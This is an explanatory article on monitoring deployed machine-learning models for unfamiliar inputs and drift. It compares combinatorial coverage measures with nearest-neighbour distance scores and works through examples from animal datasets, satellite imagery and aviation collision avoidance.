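# Combining data coverage and distance measures to detect unfamiliar inputs to deployed machine-learning systems

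## What does it mean for a deployed model to leave its training distribution?

Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs means checking, while a machine-learning model is in use, whether its inputs still resemble the data its developers trained it on. A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples. In supervised learning, the common case, each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a loan application, with the correct output, called a label, and the computer adjusts the function until its outputs mostly match the labels. Developers then measure accuracy on other examples that they held back from training. Both sets of examples usually come from the same collection effort, so the measured accuracy holds for the kinds of input collected. The training distribution is, loosely speaking, those kinds of input and how often each one appeared.

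Developers commonly assume that the data a model meets in use will come from the training distribution. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the closed-world assumption. It tends to fail outside the laboratory, for example when the seasons change, cameras age, or a bank opens its product to a new kind of customer. The model still returns an output for any input. Training examples constrain that output where they were plentiful, but where there were none, it depends on how the fitting procedure happened to extend the function, and the output may not show which case applies. The model may also rely on a pattern that held in the training data but hardly anywhere else.

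### Huskies, wolves and snow

The usual example of such a false regularity is a classifier that distinguishes huskies from wolves. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) trained it on 20 photographs, hand-picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

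Retellings sometimes leave out that the classifier in "Why Should I Trust You?" was deliberately trained to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The experiment tested whether people would notice this fault, so it is no evidence of how often ordinary training produces such a fault. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course saw ten predictions, eight of them correct. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or the background as something it might be using. The students then saw the same pictures with explanations from LIME, a tool that marks the parts of an image that weighed most in a prediction. After that, three trusted the classifier and 25 named the snow.

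LIME explains a prediction by painting over parts of a picture and measuring how the prediction changes. *LIMEtree* (2020) points out that painting a patch of snow with its average colour leaves an off-white that still looks like snow, and that using black instead gives a different explanation for the same husky. This makes the well-known picture weaker evidence that snow drove that one prediction, but it doesn't affect the model's behaviour on the 60 photographs or how the training set was put together, which are what matter here.

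Lanus, Lee and Freeman (2024), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, a set of slides from Virginia Tech, use the case to argue that explanation tools such as LIME can point to the snow but not to the root cause, which is that the training data has no huskies in snow. That seems right, but the slides leave out a complication. The missing combination pairs a condition (snow) with a label (husky). Someone who audits the training set has the labels and can find the gap by counting. A monitor in the field receives a photograph without its label, and snow on its own was common in training. Unless the monitor also records some visible trait that separates the two animals, a husky in snow will look like a familiar input.

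### Why the monitor has to work without labels

Errors in a deployed model are hard to detect promptly because the correct outputs usually aren't known yet. A cardholder reports a fraudulent charge days or weeks after it went through, and the outcome that a clinical model predicts may take months or years to appear. Solozobov (2026) calls this interval the blind period in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues report that labels typically take 10 days to arrive at the bank BGL BNP Paribas. Quality checks then delay a retrained model by another 28 days, so even a newly deployed model there reflects no data from the previous five weeks.

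Some labels never arrive. A lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) gives loan approval as a case in which only accepted or flagged applications receive a label. The model therefore helps select the labelled cases, which makes them a poor basis for judging it. Acting on a prediction can also make the true label impossible to observe. If a hospital treats a patient because a model predicted sepsis, and the patient stays well, it's hard to say afterwards whether the prediction was right. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and counted 15 that report late, missing or altered labels as an obstacle. *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition*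 (Lanus and Freeman, May 2025) adds the more basic reason that the need for a model often implies that no other system can label the same data correctly.

### A strange input and a changed stream

A monitor can therefore use only the inputs and perhaps the model's own outputs. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is a single input unlike those the training distribution produces. Drift is a change over time in the distribution of inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs, and it is a property of the whole stream. *One or two things we know about concept drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that a stream has drift exactly when its data and their arrival times are statistically dependent. Loosely, this means that a good enough statistician could guess the date of an undated item better than chance. Drift may be abrupt or gradual, and it may recur, as seasonal changes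 do.

OOD inputs and drift can occur separately. If a roadside camera delivers ten thousand ordinary frames and three ruined by a smear of mud, those three are OOD inputs, but there is almost no drift. If the share of night-time frames rises from a tenth to a half, the stream has drifted, even though the training data contained every kind of frame in it. To detect that drift, a monitor has to assess a window, meaning a batch of consecutive inputs, but in a large window three muddy frames barely change the average. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation of a software package for checking machine-learning data, warns of this dilution and treats checks on individual inputs and checks on windows as both necessary.

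### When the inputs stay the same and the answers change

Drift in the inputs alone, which many writers call virtual drift or covariate shift, does not change the correct answer for any given input. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night. Such drift may or may not reduce a model's performance. Simonetto and colleagues left a baseline model for the bank's transactions without retraining and scored it in batches over several years, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the labels and 0 is no better than chance. The score started at 0.56, ranged between 0.52 and 0.61, and ended at 0.54. These swings were large enough to worry the bank, since a difference of 0.01 corresponded to some 3,000 transactions.

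Hospital data show a similar pattern. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model from 2008–2010 to intensive-care patients admitted in 2017–2019. Per 100 patients, the shift in the data was associated with one additional missed case among the 11 who had sepsis and seven additional false alarms among the 89 who did not. Performance clearly declined but did not collapse. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that performance was a poor proxy for drift in the images, including X-rays from the time when COVID-19 emerged, since inputs can change considerably with little change in accuracy.

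Real drift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. It is also called concept drift, though some writers use that term for every kind of drift. For example, after an economic downturn, loan applicants who would have repaid last year now default. DataEval's documentation gives the example of a new vehicle variant that resembles an existing class but belongs in a different one. In both cases, the rule the model learned is out of date even for the most familiar kinds of input.

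No measure of inputs alone can detect this second change. Suppose exactly the same loan applications arrive in two different months. Few of the first month's applicants go on to default, but many of the second month's do, after a recession has begun. Any quantity calculated from the applications alone will be identical for both months. Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025) say at the outset of *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* that without labels they can detect drift only where the inputs change too.

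Experiments show that monitors can miss a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Solozobov injected artificial drift into a public set of about 590,000 card transactions and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of label-free indicators caught every case in which the inputs changed, whether or not the relation also changed, but missed the case in which only the relation changed. Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, built a simulator from a survey on mental health in the technology industry and altered the strength of individual cause-and-effect links. These changes exposed weaknesses in a classifier that standard statistical monitors missed.

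How much this matters depends on how often the relation between inputs and outputs changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Simonetto and colleagues think that both change together in many real applications, in which case a monitor of inputs may still raise an alarm, though only in response to the change in inputs. Fraud is harder to catch this way because, as Solozobov notes, fraudsters adapt while keeping the statistical profile of legitimate customers. Coverage and distance measures are both calculated from inputs, so neither they nor any combination of them can detect a change in the relation alone.

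### Training distribution, operating envelope and operational design domain

An input can fall outside the training distribution, the operating envelope or the operational design domain (ODD), and the three are easily confused. The operating envelope is the set of conditions under which a model's performance is known from data. Lanus and colleagues describe performance there as "well defined", though it may be poor. The ODD is the set of conditions under which the designers declare that a system may be used. The term comes from automated driving, and BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) gives the industry definition as the operating conditions under which a driving system "is specifically designed to function", including limits of geography, weather and time of day. Because designers choose the ODD, they can write it down before collecting any data. A car at level 5, the highest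 level of automation, has an ODD with no limits, according to iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles*, which summarises the international standard, so no training set could cover it.

An input can be inside an ODD but outside the training data. In *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) imagine a learned component that assists with take-off. Its ODD covers altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above, at speeds up to Mach 0.4, but in the example there are too few take-off records from airfields below sea level to train on. A take-off at 500 feet below sea level is therefore within the component's ODD but unfamiliar to the model inside it. They propose giving the model its own narrower ODD, which starts at sea level.

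In the same example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so those take-offs fall outside the ODD as written. If the engineers had good test results from cargo flights, the take-offs would be inside the operating envelope but outside the ODD. The ODD itself may also be incomplete. Kaakai and colleagues use "novelty" only for data that satisfy every limit in an ODD but would have fallen outside it if the designers had thought to include one more parameter.

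An input can also be within the training distribution but outside the operating envelope, or the reverse. Hodge and colleagues mention a rare traffic sign that appears in only a few training images, perhaps too few for the model to learn it. If the test set has no image of that sign, the sign is outside the envelope because nobody knows how the model performs on it. An aircraft detector that Lanus and colleagues discuss is an example of the reverse. It was trained on satellite images of Southern California, and its performance dropped on images from the north of the state, which contained combinations of conditions that the southern images lacked. The training data did not fully cover the north, but the engineers knew from the test what performance to expect there.

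Lanus and Freeman propose estimating the operating envelope by listing the combinations of conditions that occur in the training data. This takes little work and requires no labels from the field. But it would count the rare sign as inside the envelope and leave out parts of Northern California, so it is best used as a substitute for test results when there are none.

### Two questions about a new input

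Lanus and colleagues describe a sponsor who has a model trained in the desert and an upcoming mission in the Arctic. Suppose the model detects vehicles and an unlabeled image arrives from the Arctic. Two questions about the image are fairly natural.

An input can be unfamiliar because the training data lacked its combination of conditions. For an image, these conditions come from metadata such as season, time of day and sensor angle, which stand in for the content of the picture. For example, a training set might include snow at noon and bare ground in the evening, but no snow in the evening. An image of snow in the evening would then combine familiar conditions in a new way. Combinatorial coverage (CC) and set difference combinatorial coverage (SDCC) count such present and absent combinations across whole datasets. To use them, someone has to decide beforehand which conditions to record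 and how to divide each into a finite list of values.

The other measure is a distance score, which is how far the image lies from the nearest training data. Computing it requires representing each image as a list of numbers, often taken from inside a neural network. Nobody has to name the conditions that matter, but the choice of numbers determines which differences between images affect the score.

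Distance measures are more developed as monitors than combinatorial methods are. DataEval already includes a nearest-neighbour distance check for single inputs and for batches. In May 2025, Lanus and Freeman wrote that combinatorial methods had been demonstrated mainly in testing before deployment, and that using them for monitoring afterwards was still a proposal. Few monitoring methods of any kind have been tested in live use. Naveed and colleagues found that, of 78 sources presenting an approach or a tool, nine evaluated it in live production and 45 offered no formal evaluation.

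## How is coverage of feature interactions measured?

Coverage measures come from software testing, where engineers can try only a tiny fraction of a program's possible inputs. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) gives the example of a device with 20 inputs, each with 10 possible values. There are 10²⁰ possible combinations, but most budgets allow only a few hundred tests. However, few failures depend on all 20 inputs at once. If a microwave oven fails whenever the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, the other settings don't matter, so any set of tests that includes every pair of settings will expose the fault.

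Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier counts for other software. In 109 recalls of medical devices, tests of every pair of settings would have found 97% of the flaws, and the most complicated flaw took four conditions to trigger. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the failures, and no failure took more than six. NIST, the US standards institute that employs Kuhn, now calls this pattern the interaction rule and still reports no failure that took more than six factors to trigger. The pattern does not always hold for pairs. In planning software for NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, tests of all pairs found only about half of the engine and interface bugs. Kuhn calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive" in *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*.

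Testers first used the rule to generate tests and then to measure existing ones. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe 7,489 tests that engineers had written for spacecraft software with 82 variables. For 82% of the pairs of variables, the tests included every possible pair of values. The calculation needs only a table with a row for each test and a column for each variable, so nobody has to run the software. A training set has the same shape, with a row for each example and a column for each feature.

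There was also a practical reason to try the method on data. Standards for critical aviation software measure how thoroughly tests exercise the conditions and decisions in the code, but a neural network's behaviour comes mostly from its training data. In *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, a 2024 poster from NIST and Virginia Tech, Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues add that accidents often involve several conditions together. In one of their examples, a camera failed to recognise a white truck against a bright sky. In another, sensors missed lane markings and pedestrians because of the car's shifting angle in the rain and the direction of the sun. A training set could contain many white trucks and many bright skies but no picture with both.

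The interaction rule doesn't automatically apply to machine-learning models, though. It describes faults in written code, where one test is usually enough to show whether a combination triggers a fault. A model learns from repeated examples, and counts of software bugs are not evidence of how many factors its errors involve. Most published examples use pairs because they are the simplest case, but pairs may not be enough.

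### The two formulas

A factor is a feature, or an item of metadata, with a finite list of values. A t-way interaction is a particular set of values for t factors, so snow together with evening is a two-way interaction. The universe is all the factor values, and the possible combinations of them, that the analyst has chosen to consider. Write Uₜ for the set of t-way interactions in the universe and Dₜ for those that occur at least once in a dataset D. Combinatorial coverage is then

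CCₜ(D) = |Dₜ| / |Uₜ|

where the vertical bars stand for the number of members in a set. It runs from 0 to 1, and a second copy of an example adds nothing to it.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, defined a second measure for comparing two datasets. The set difference combinatorial coverage of B relative to A is

SDCCₜ(B ∖ A) = |Bₜ ∖ Aₜ| / |Bₜ|

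where Bₜ ∖ Aₜ is the set of interactions that occur in B but not in A. A value of 0 means that A contains every interaction in B, and a value of 1 means that the two have no interaction in common.

NIST's documents also use a stricter measure of coverage that is easy to confuse with CC. In a small table of tests for four on-off variables, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei count the pairs of variables for which all four combinations of values occur. Two of the six pairs of variables meet this condition, so the coverage is 33%. For the same example, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021), in *Combinatorial Coverage Difference Measurement*, count the individual interactions and get 19 out of 24, or 79%, which is the CC. The spacecraft figure of 82% uses the stricter measure.

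### A worked example with five animals

The documentation for *CODEX* (Coverage of Data Explorer), a Python package from the Virginia Tech National Security Institute, includes an example that compares two datasets of four animals each, which differ in only one animal.

| Animal | Hair | Live birth | Ecosystem | Appears in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | No | Yes | Ocean | Both |
| Wolf | Yes | Yes | Woods | Both |
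| Owl | No | No | Woods | Both |
| Otter | Yes | Yes | Ocean | First only |
| Fox | Yes | Yes | Arctic | Second only |

The universe includes a fourth ecosystem, desert, in which none of the animals lives. The three factors form three pairs (the "4 choose 2" in the documentation is a mistake). Hair and live birth have 2 × 2 = 4 possible pairs of values, hair and ecosystem have 2 × 4 = 8, and live birth and ecosystem also have 8, for a total of 4 + 8 + 8 = 20 two-way interactions.

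The first dataset contains 3 of the 4 interactions between hair and live birth, 4 of the 8 between hair and ecosystem, and 3 of the 8 between live birth and ecosystem. Its CC is therefore 10/20, or 50%. The second dataset contains 3, 4 and 4 of these interactions, respectively, so its CC is 11/20, or 55%.

Two of the second dataset's 11 interactions, hair in the Arctic and live birth in the Arctic, are missing from the first, so the SDCC of the second relative to the first is 2/11, or 18%. The SDCC of the first relative to the second is 1/10, because only one of the first dataset's 10 interactions, hair in the ocean, is missing from the second. The second dataset does have live birth in the ocean, because it includes the orca.

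A monitor needs to measure the share of the new data's interactions that are missing from the training data, because the risk comes from those interactions. Satellite images of California show how much the direction of comparison can matter. According to the slides by Lanus and colleagues, the northern images contained 98% of the two-way interactions in the southern ones, but the southern images contained only 88% of those in the northern ones. The SDCC is therefore 0.12 for a model trained in the south and used in the north, and 0.02 for the reverse. The southern set was larger, with 21,151 images to the north's 10,849 according to the abstract of *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, so the number of images is a poor guide to coverage.

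A symmetric measure would not show this difference. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker's 2021 paper includes one such measure, Jaccard similarity, which is the number of interactions two datasets share divided by the number that occur in either. For the animals, it is 9/12, or 75%, whichever dataset is used for training.

### The uncovered share of one input

The same calculation works for a single input. An input with k factors has C(k, t) t-way interactions, one for each way to choose t of the k factors. The input's uncovered share is the fraction of these interactions that never occur in the training data. It equals the SDCC of a dataset that contains only that input.

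Suppose a model has trained on the first four animals and is then given a fox. The fox has three two-way interactions. Hair with live birth already appeared in the wolf, but the two interactions that involve the Arctic are new, so the uncovered share is 2/3. A much simpler check would also have caught the fox, because no training animal lived in the Arctic.

Each of the otter's three values appears in the second dataset, so for a model trained on that dataset, a check on single values finds nothing new. But the combination of hair and ocean does not appear, and two-way coverage, which is meant to detect such gaps, gives an uncovered share of 1/3.

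With more factors, the uncovered share of a clearly odd input can be tiny. Fifty factors form 1,225 pairs, so one unseen value affects 49 pairs, or 4%, and one unseen pair of familiar values amounts to less than 0.1%. In a 2022 paper with the same title as the slides, Tyler Cody, Lanus and colleagues avoid this problem by treating an image as uncovered if even one of its interactions is missing. That works with their four factors and six pairs. With 1,225 pairs, each with an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being new, about 71% of inputs would count as uncovered. Real factors are not independent, so the true figure would differ, but such a strict rule is clearly practical only with a short list of factors.

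A list of the missing interactions is often more useful than either number, since an operator can act on knowing that no training image combined snow with evening. The list should contain only the smallest missing interactions. If snow with evening is missing, so is every three-way interaction that includes both, and with 50 factors, each input that has this pair has 48 of those. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker describe a filter that removes these larger interactions. In the fox example, the list only needs to show that the Arctic is new.

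### The SDCC of a window

To check a window, a monitor collects all the distinct interactions in it and calculates their SDCC relative to the training data. The window's SDCC can't be calculated by averaging the uncovered shares of its inputs. The fox alone has an uncovered share of 2/3, but a window containing the fox, orca, wolf and owl has an SDCC of 2/11, because the other animals add familiar interactions to the denominator.

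SDCC also counts each missing interaction once, however many inputs contain it, which can be misleading. In their 2022 experiment, Cody and colleagues compared rotated images of handwritten digits with upright ones, using four factors. The SDCC of the rotated digits was 0.07 at both 15 and 60 degrees, but only 161 of the 10,000 images had any missing interaction at 15 degrees, compared with 2,126 at 60 degrees. A monitor that reported only SDCC would not have distinguished the two sets of images. The share of inputs with at least one missing interaction is just as easy to calculate, and it makes sense to report both.

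SDCC also depends on the size of the window. For example, a stream might have 100 common interactions, all present in the training data, and 20 rare ones, all absent from it, that each appear in one input out of 1,000. A window of 100 inputs will contain nearly all of the common interactions and on average about two of the rare ones, for an SDCC of around 2%. A window of 10,000 inputs will contain practically all 120 interactions, for an SDCC of about 17%. SDCC rises even though the stream hasn't changed, because once a window contains most of the common interactions, enlarging it mainly adds rare ones, which are also the most likely to be missing from the training data.

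SDCC values are therefore comparable only between windows of similar size. A sensible baseline is the SDCC of equally large batches of ordinary data that the developers kept out of training. Measuring in the opposite direction, from the training data to the window, could reveal that some kind of input has stopped arriving. But this measurement depends even more on size, because any small window will lack most of what a large training set contains.

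### From presence to frequency

One example of snow in the evening covers that interaction, but it may not be enough for a model to learn anything about it. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) see this as a main difference between software testing, where one test can expose a fault, and machine learning, where a model adjusts its weights through repetition. They measure how unevenly the training data represents its interactions. In a pilot study on one open dataset, they found that performance could rise or fall with the imbalance.

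CODEX reports frequency coverage as the share of examples that contain each interaction. In the first animal dataset, live birth in the ocean has a frequency of 2/4, and hair in the ocean has a frequency of 1/4. A monitor could count an interaction as poorly covered if it appears in fewer than a minimum number of training examples, such as 20. The right minimum depends on the model and the task.

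Comparing frequencies also reveals some forms of drift that SDCC misses. When the roadside camera sends more night-time frames than before, their frequency rises, but SDCC stays at zero because none of the frames is of a new kind. In their June 2021 white paper, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker call an interaction "distinguishing" for one dataset if it is more than T times as frequent there as in another, where the analyst chooses the threshold T. They had classification and fault-finding in mind, but the same test could compare a window with the training data.

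Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker (2021) developed this idea, which they called combination frequency differencing, in a further white paper that December. NIST said in January 2025 that it was still working on that paper. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2022) applied the method to circuits that give each computer chip a kind of fingerprint. Most recently, Badorf, Durso and colleagues (2026) used it in *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* and found it about as good as a standard statistical method for reducing the number of features. None of these applications monitors a deployed model. One obstacle is that possible interactions often outnumber observations, so some will look unusually frequent in a window by chance, as Kuhn and colleagues warned in June 2021.

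### Counting with and without labels

For a labelled dataset, the analyst must decide whether to treat the label as a factor. CODEX can leave it out, require it in every interaction, or treat it like any other column. Requiring it shows which contexts each class appears in, which is how an audit finds that huskies never occur with snow. The developers know of no natural use for the third option.

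A deployed monitor has no labels, so it cannot use factors that depend on them. This affects which published results carry over to deployment. Two of the four factors in the digit experiment depend on the label: the digit itself, and whether it is one of those with a closed loop (0, 6, 8 and 9), which Cody and colleagues looked up from the label. The other two are the image's average brightness and its region in a map that a neural network produced. Only those two would be available in deployment, leaving one pair of factors instead of six.

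A monitor that uses the model's prediction in place of the label can miss new pairs that the label would reveal. If huskies never appeared with snow in training, the monitor would flag a snowy image that the model classified as a husky. But the classifier trained on snowy wolves classifies a husky in snow as a wolf, and wolf with snow is a familiar pair, so the monitor does not flag the image.

### What the analyst has to supply

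These measures depend heavily on the choice of universe. In a second version of the animal example, Lanus and Freeman keep the orca, wolf, otter and owl but allow only two ecosystems, ocean and woods. This reduces the number of possible interactions from 20 to 12. The same 10 are present, so coverage rises from 50% to 83%. CODEX can also derive a universe from the dataset itself, which is convenient but leaves out any value that never occurred there. A live monitor built that way needs an extra "other" value for each factor to represent new values, such as a fox.

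Choosing the factors is harder than listing their values. Lanus and Freeman warn that coverage becomes misleading if the universe includes factors that don't affect the model or omits some that do. To find the relevant factors, they withhold one interaction at a time from the training data, train a new model and check whether performance changes. This takes a training run per interaction, so it is practical only for a handful of candidates. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a 2026 paper on vision-based landing, engineers often use machine learning because they can't specify the operating domain, in which case they may not be able to list the factors either.

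Continuous values must be divided into bins. The usual options are bins of equal width, bins with equal numbers of examples, and bins that are meaningful in the application, such as temperatures below and above freezing. The CODEX developers think the last kind is probably best. Software testers justify binning by assuming that a program that works for one value in a bin works for all of them, but that isn't guaranteed for a model. Wide bins can hide gaps, and narrow bins create meaningless gaps. If bins hold equal numbers of training examples, every bin contains training data, so a check on single factors can never find a gap, and an extreme new value falls into the top or bottom bin. NIST advises testers to keep each factor to fewer than about 10 values.

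The analyst should also remove impossible combinations from the universe, since no amount of data will cover them, but must do so carefully because a combination missing from the data may still be possible. Both animal datasets lack an animal that has hair and doesn't bear live young, yet the platypus has hair and lays eggs. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker discuss a vehicle simulation that includes snow under cloudy skies and dry weather under sunny skies, but no snow under sunny skies. Assuming that the data already contains everything relevant would be unsafe for a car, so the analyst should assume that snow under sunny skies will eventually occur.

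Mistakes of this sort distort CC because its denominator is the size of the universe. They don't affect SDCC or the uncovered share, which depend only on the new data and the training data. If a new input contains a combination that the analyst thought impossible, that combination counts as uncovered, like any other that is missing from the training data. It may also be a sign of a broken sensor.

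### Factor values at run time

The monitor also needs the factor values of each new input when it arrives. For a loan application, these are the model's own inputs. For images and signals, CODEX uses a separate table of metadata. Some metadata, such as the time, location and camera angle, comes with the image. Other metadata, such as the weather or road condition, may exist for the training set only because somebody went through the images and recorded it, which nobody will do for a live video stream.

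A second model could read these conditions from the image. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) investigates using vision-language models, which process images and text together, to do this. They need no special training for each condition, whereas building a dedicated detector for every type of road marking and weather would take enormous effort. The paper suggests they could be used to continuously monitor a vehicle's ODD.

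Such a model will sometimes be wrong, and coverage measures magnify its errors. If it identifies each of 50 factors with 99% accuracy, and the errors are independent, about 39% of images will have at least one wrong value. Each wrong value affects 49 pairs, any of which may look new when it is not, or hide a pair that is new. The second model may also be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, which it is meant to detect. An engineer would want to measure its accuracy for each factor separately and drop the factors that it identifies poorly.

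### Discretising an aviation ODD

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) expects developers to show that their test data covers the whole ODD of a learned component, but does not specify how. The most detailed recent procedure for building a universe comes from the German Aerospace Center, in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen et al., 2026). Engineers first merge related parameters, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. They then work out which parameters depend on each other, use these dependencies to remove irrelevant combinations, divide what remains into bins, and count the bins that contain data.

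They tried the procedure on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. It has five inputs, which they divided as follows:

- relative altitude of the other aircraft: 100 bins, each slightly smaller than the height of an Airbus A320
- own vertical speed: 32 bins
- the other aircraft's vertical speed: 32 bins
- time until the aircraft are closest: 60 bins of one second
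- previous advice to the pilot: 9 values

This makes 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues reduced the last advice to a single value because it doesn't describe the positions of the aircraft, and the other aircraft's vertical speed to a single value because it was constant in their simulations. That left 192,000 combinations. They then removed encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically or are too far apart to collide in the time left, which reduced the number to 76,416. For example, an aircraft that can climb at most 3,200 feet per minute can't close a gap of 1,500 feet in 10 seconds.

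The 1.97 million rows of simulation data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%, and 2,001 of the 76,416, or 2.62%. Low coverage is expected because the simulations were not designed for it, and the procedure lists the missing combinations for the next round of simulations. But most of the reduction in combinations came from fixing two inputs. One of them was fixed only because the simulations kept the other aircraft level, so a version for real encounters would have to restore that input's 32 bins.

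The procedure needs two changes before a monitor could use it. First, it would need to count t-way interactions, which involve fewer inputs, instead of full combinations of all the inputs. The three inputs that still vary have 192,000 full combinations but only 11,120 two-way interactions. Second, it would need to allow for the combinations that Stefani and colleagues removed as harmless or very unlikely to lead to a collision. Of the 6,455 combinations that occurred in the data, 4,454 were among those removed. A monitor that treated them as impossible would raise an alarm when aircraft were safely flying away from each other.

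Such counts don't show how the data is distributed among the bins. In an August 2026 follow-up, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues compared the data for each input with the distribution they thought it should have. For relative altitude, about 90% of the bins contained data, but most of the data lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft, whereas they wanted a broad spread out to 2,800 feet.

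Stefani and colleagues used two measures of the mismatch between the intended and actual distribution of data across bins. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the sum over all bins of P × log(P/Q), where P is the intended share of data in a bin and Q is the actual share. It is zero for a perfect match and very sensitive to bins that should contain data but don't. Cramér's V takes the squared difference between the actual and expected count in each bin, divides it by the expected count, adds up the results, divides by the total number of examples and takes the square root. On the scales they adopted, the altitude data failed on Kullback–Leibler divergence, with 1.04, but rated "good" on Cramér's V, with 0.17. So even when a measure considers how much data each bin contains, rather than just whether it contains any, the result can depend on the formula. The usual chi-squared test was not useful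 because, with nearly two million rows, it rejected even data that matched its target almost perfectly.

### What the check costs

If n factors have v values each, there are C(n, t) × vᵗ possible t-way interactions. The table gives the numbers for 50 factors with five values each.

| t | Lookups for one input | Interactions in the universe | Storage at one bit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 30,625 | about 4 kilobytes |
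| 3 | 19,600 | 2,450,000 | about 0.3 megabytes |
| 4 | 230,300 | 143,937,500 | about 18 megabytes |

The number of interactions grows quickly, but a monitor only has to record once which interactions occur in the training data and then look up those in each new input. For pairs, that means 1,225 lookups in a four-kilobyte table, which takes far less computation than running a neural network on an image. Even four-way checks are feasible on ordinary hardware, though storing a four-byte count for each interaction instead of a single bit would take about 576 megabytes. Inferring the factor values from an image is likely to take far more computation than the lookups.

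Data is the tighter limit. Testers can deliberately pack many interactions into each test. For the device with 20 inputs of 10 values, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo estimate that about 20,000 well-chosen tests would cover all 48,450,000 four-way interactions. Training data, however, mostly contains whatever combinations happen to occur. If two conditions each occur independently in 1% of images, 100,000 images will contain about ten examples of the pair. For three such conditions, the expected number is 0.1. Coverage falls as t increases even in tests that engineers write by hand. At the train manufacturer Bombardier, Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker report average coverage of 78.6% for two-way interactions, 57% for three-way and 13% for six-way. A three-way monitor will therefore flag many inputs only because the training set was too small to contain similar ones.

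## How is the distance between new inputs and training data measured?

A monitor can calculate a distance score for a single input by comparing it with training examples, or for a window of inputs by comparing their distribution with that of the training data. A window can be unusual even when none of its inputs is. For example, Hodge and colleagues list, among the causes of input drift, a software module that works in Celsius while the rest of the system assumes Fahrenheit. A reading of 20 looks familiar on its own because it is an ordinary winter temperature in Fahrenheit, but a whole year with no reading above 40 looks unfamiliar.

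### Distance between two examples

Euclidean distance is the length of a straight line between two points. If x and y are examples with n numerical features, it is

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]

The distance between two inputs depends on the units of their features. If loan applications list income in dollars and age in years, two applicants whose incomes differ by $1,000 are farther apart than two whose ages differ by 40 years. Engineers usually divide each feature by its standard deviation in the training data, so that a typical difference counts about equally in every feature. This removes the effect of units, but it also gives a feature that is irrelevant to the correct output about as much influence as one that determines it.

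Hamming distance is the number of features on which two examples differ. It suits categorical features such as ecosystem, whose values can't be subtracted from each other. In the animal example, the fox differs from the wolf only in its ecosystem, so the distance is 1. The otter is also at distance 1 from its nearest neighbours in the second dataset. Hamming distance therefore gives both animals the same score, although only the fox has a feature value that is absent from the training data.

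The same idea works inside a neural network, whose units (neurons) each output a number for every input. In a common type of network, many of these numbers are zero. A monitor can record which neurons output zero for each training example, and accept a new input if its pattern of zeros differs from a recorded one in only a few neurons. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier monitor that does this.

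### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

A training set has thousands or millions of examples, so a monitor needs a rule for turning many distances into one score. It could take the distance to the nearest example, but then a single ruined training image would make every similarly ruined image look familiar. Using the k-th nearest example makes this less likely, because k examples have to lie close by. If x₍ₖ₎ is the training example that is k-th closest to x, the score is

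rₖ(x) = d(x, x₍ₖ₎)

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, introduced a distance-based score for image classifiers. They ran every training image through the classifier, stored the list of numbers from its second-to-last layer, and scaled each list to length 1. They processed each new image the same way, and its score was the distance from its list to the k-th nearest stored list. With 50,000 training images, they chose k = 50 for a dataset with 10 classes and k = 200 for one with 100 classes.

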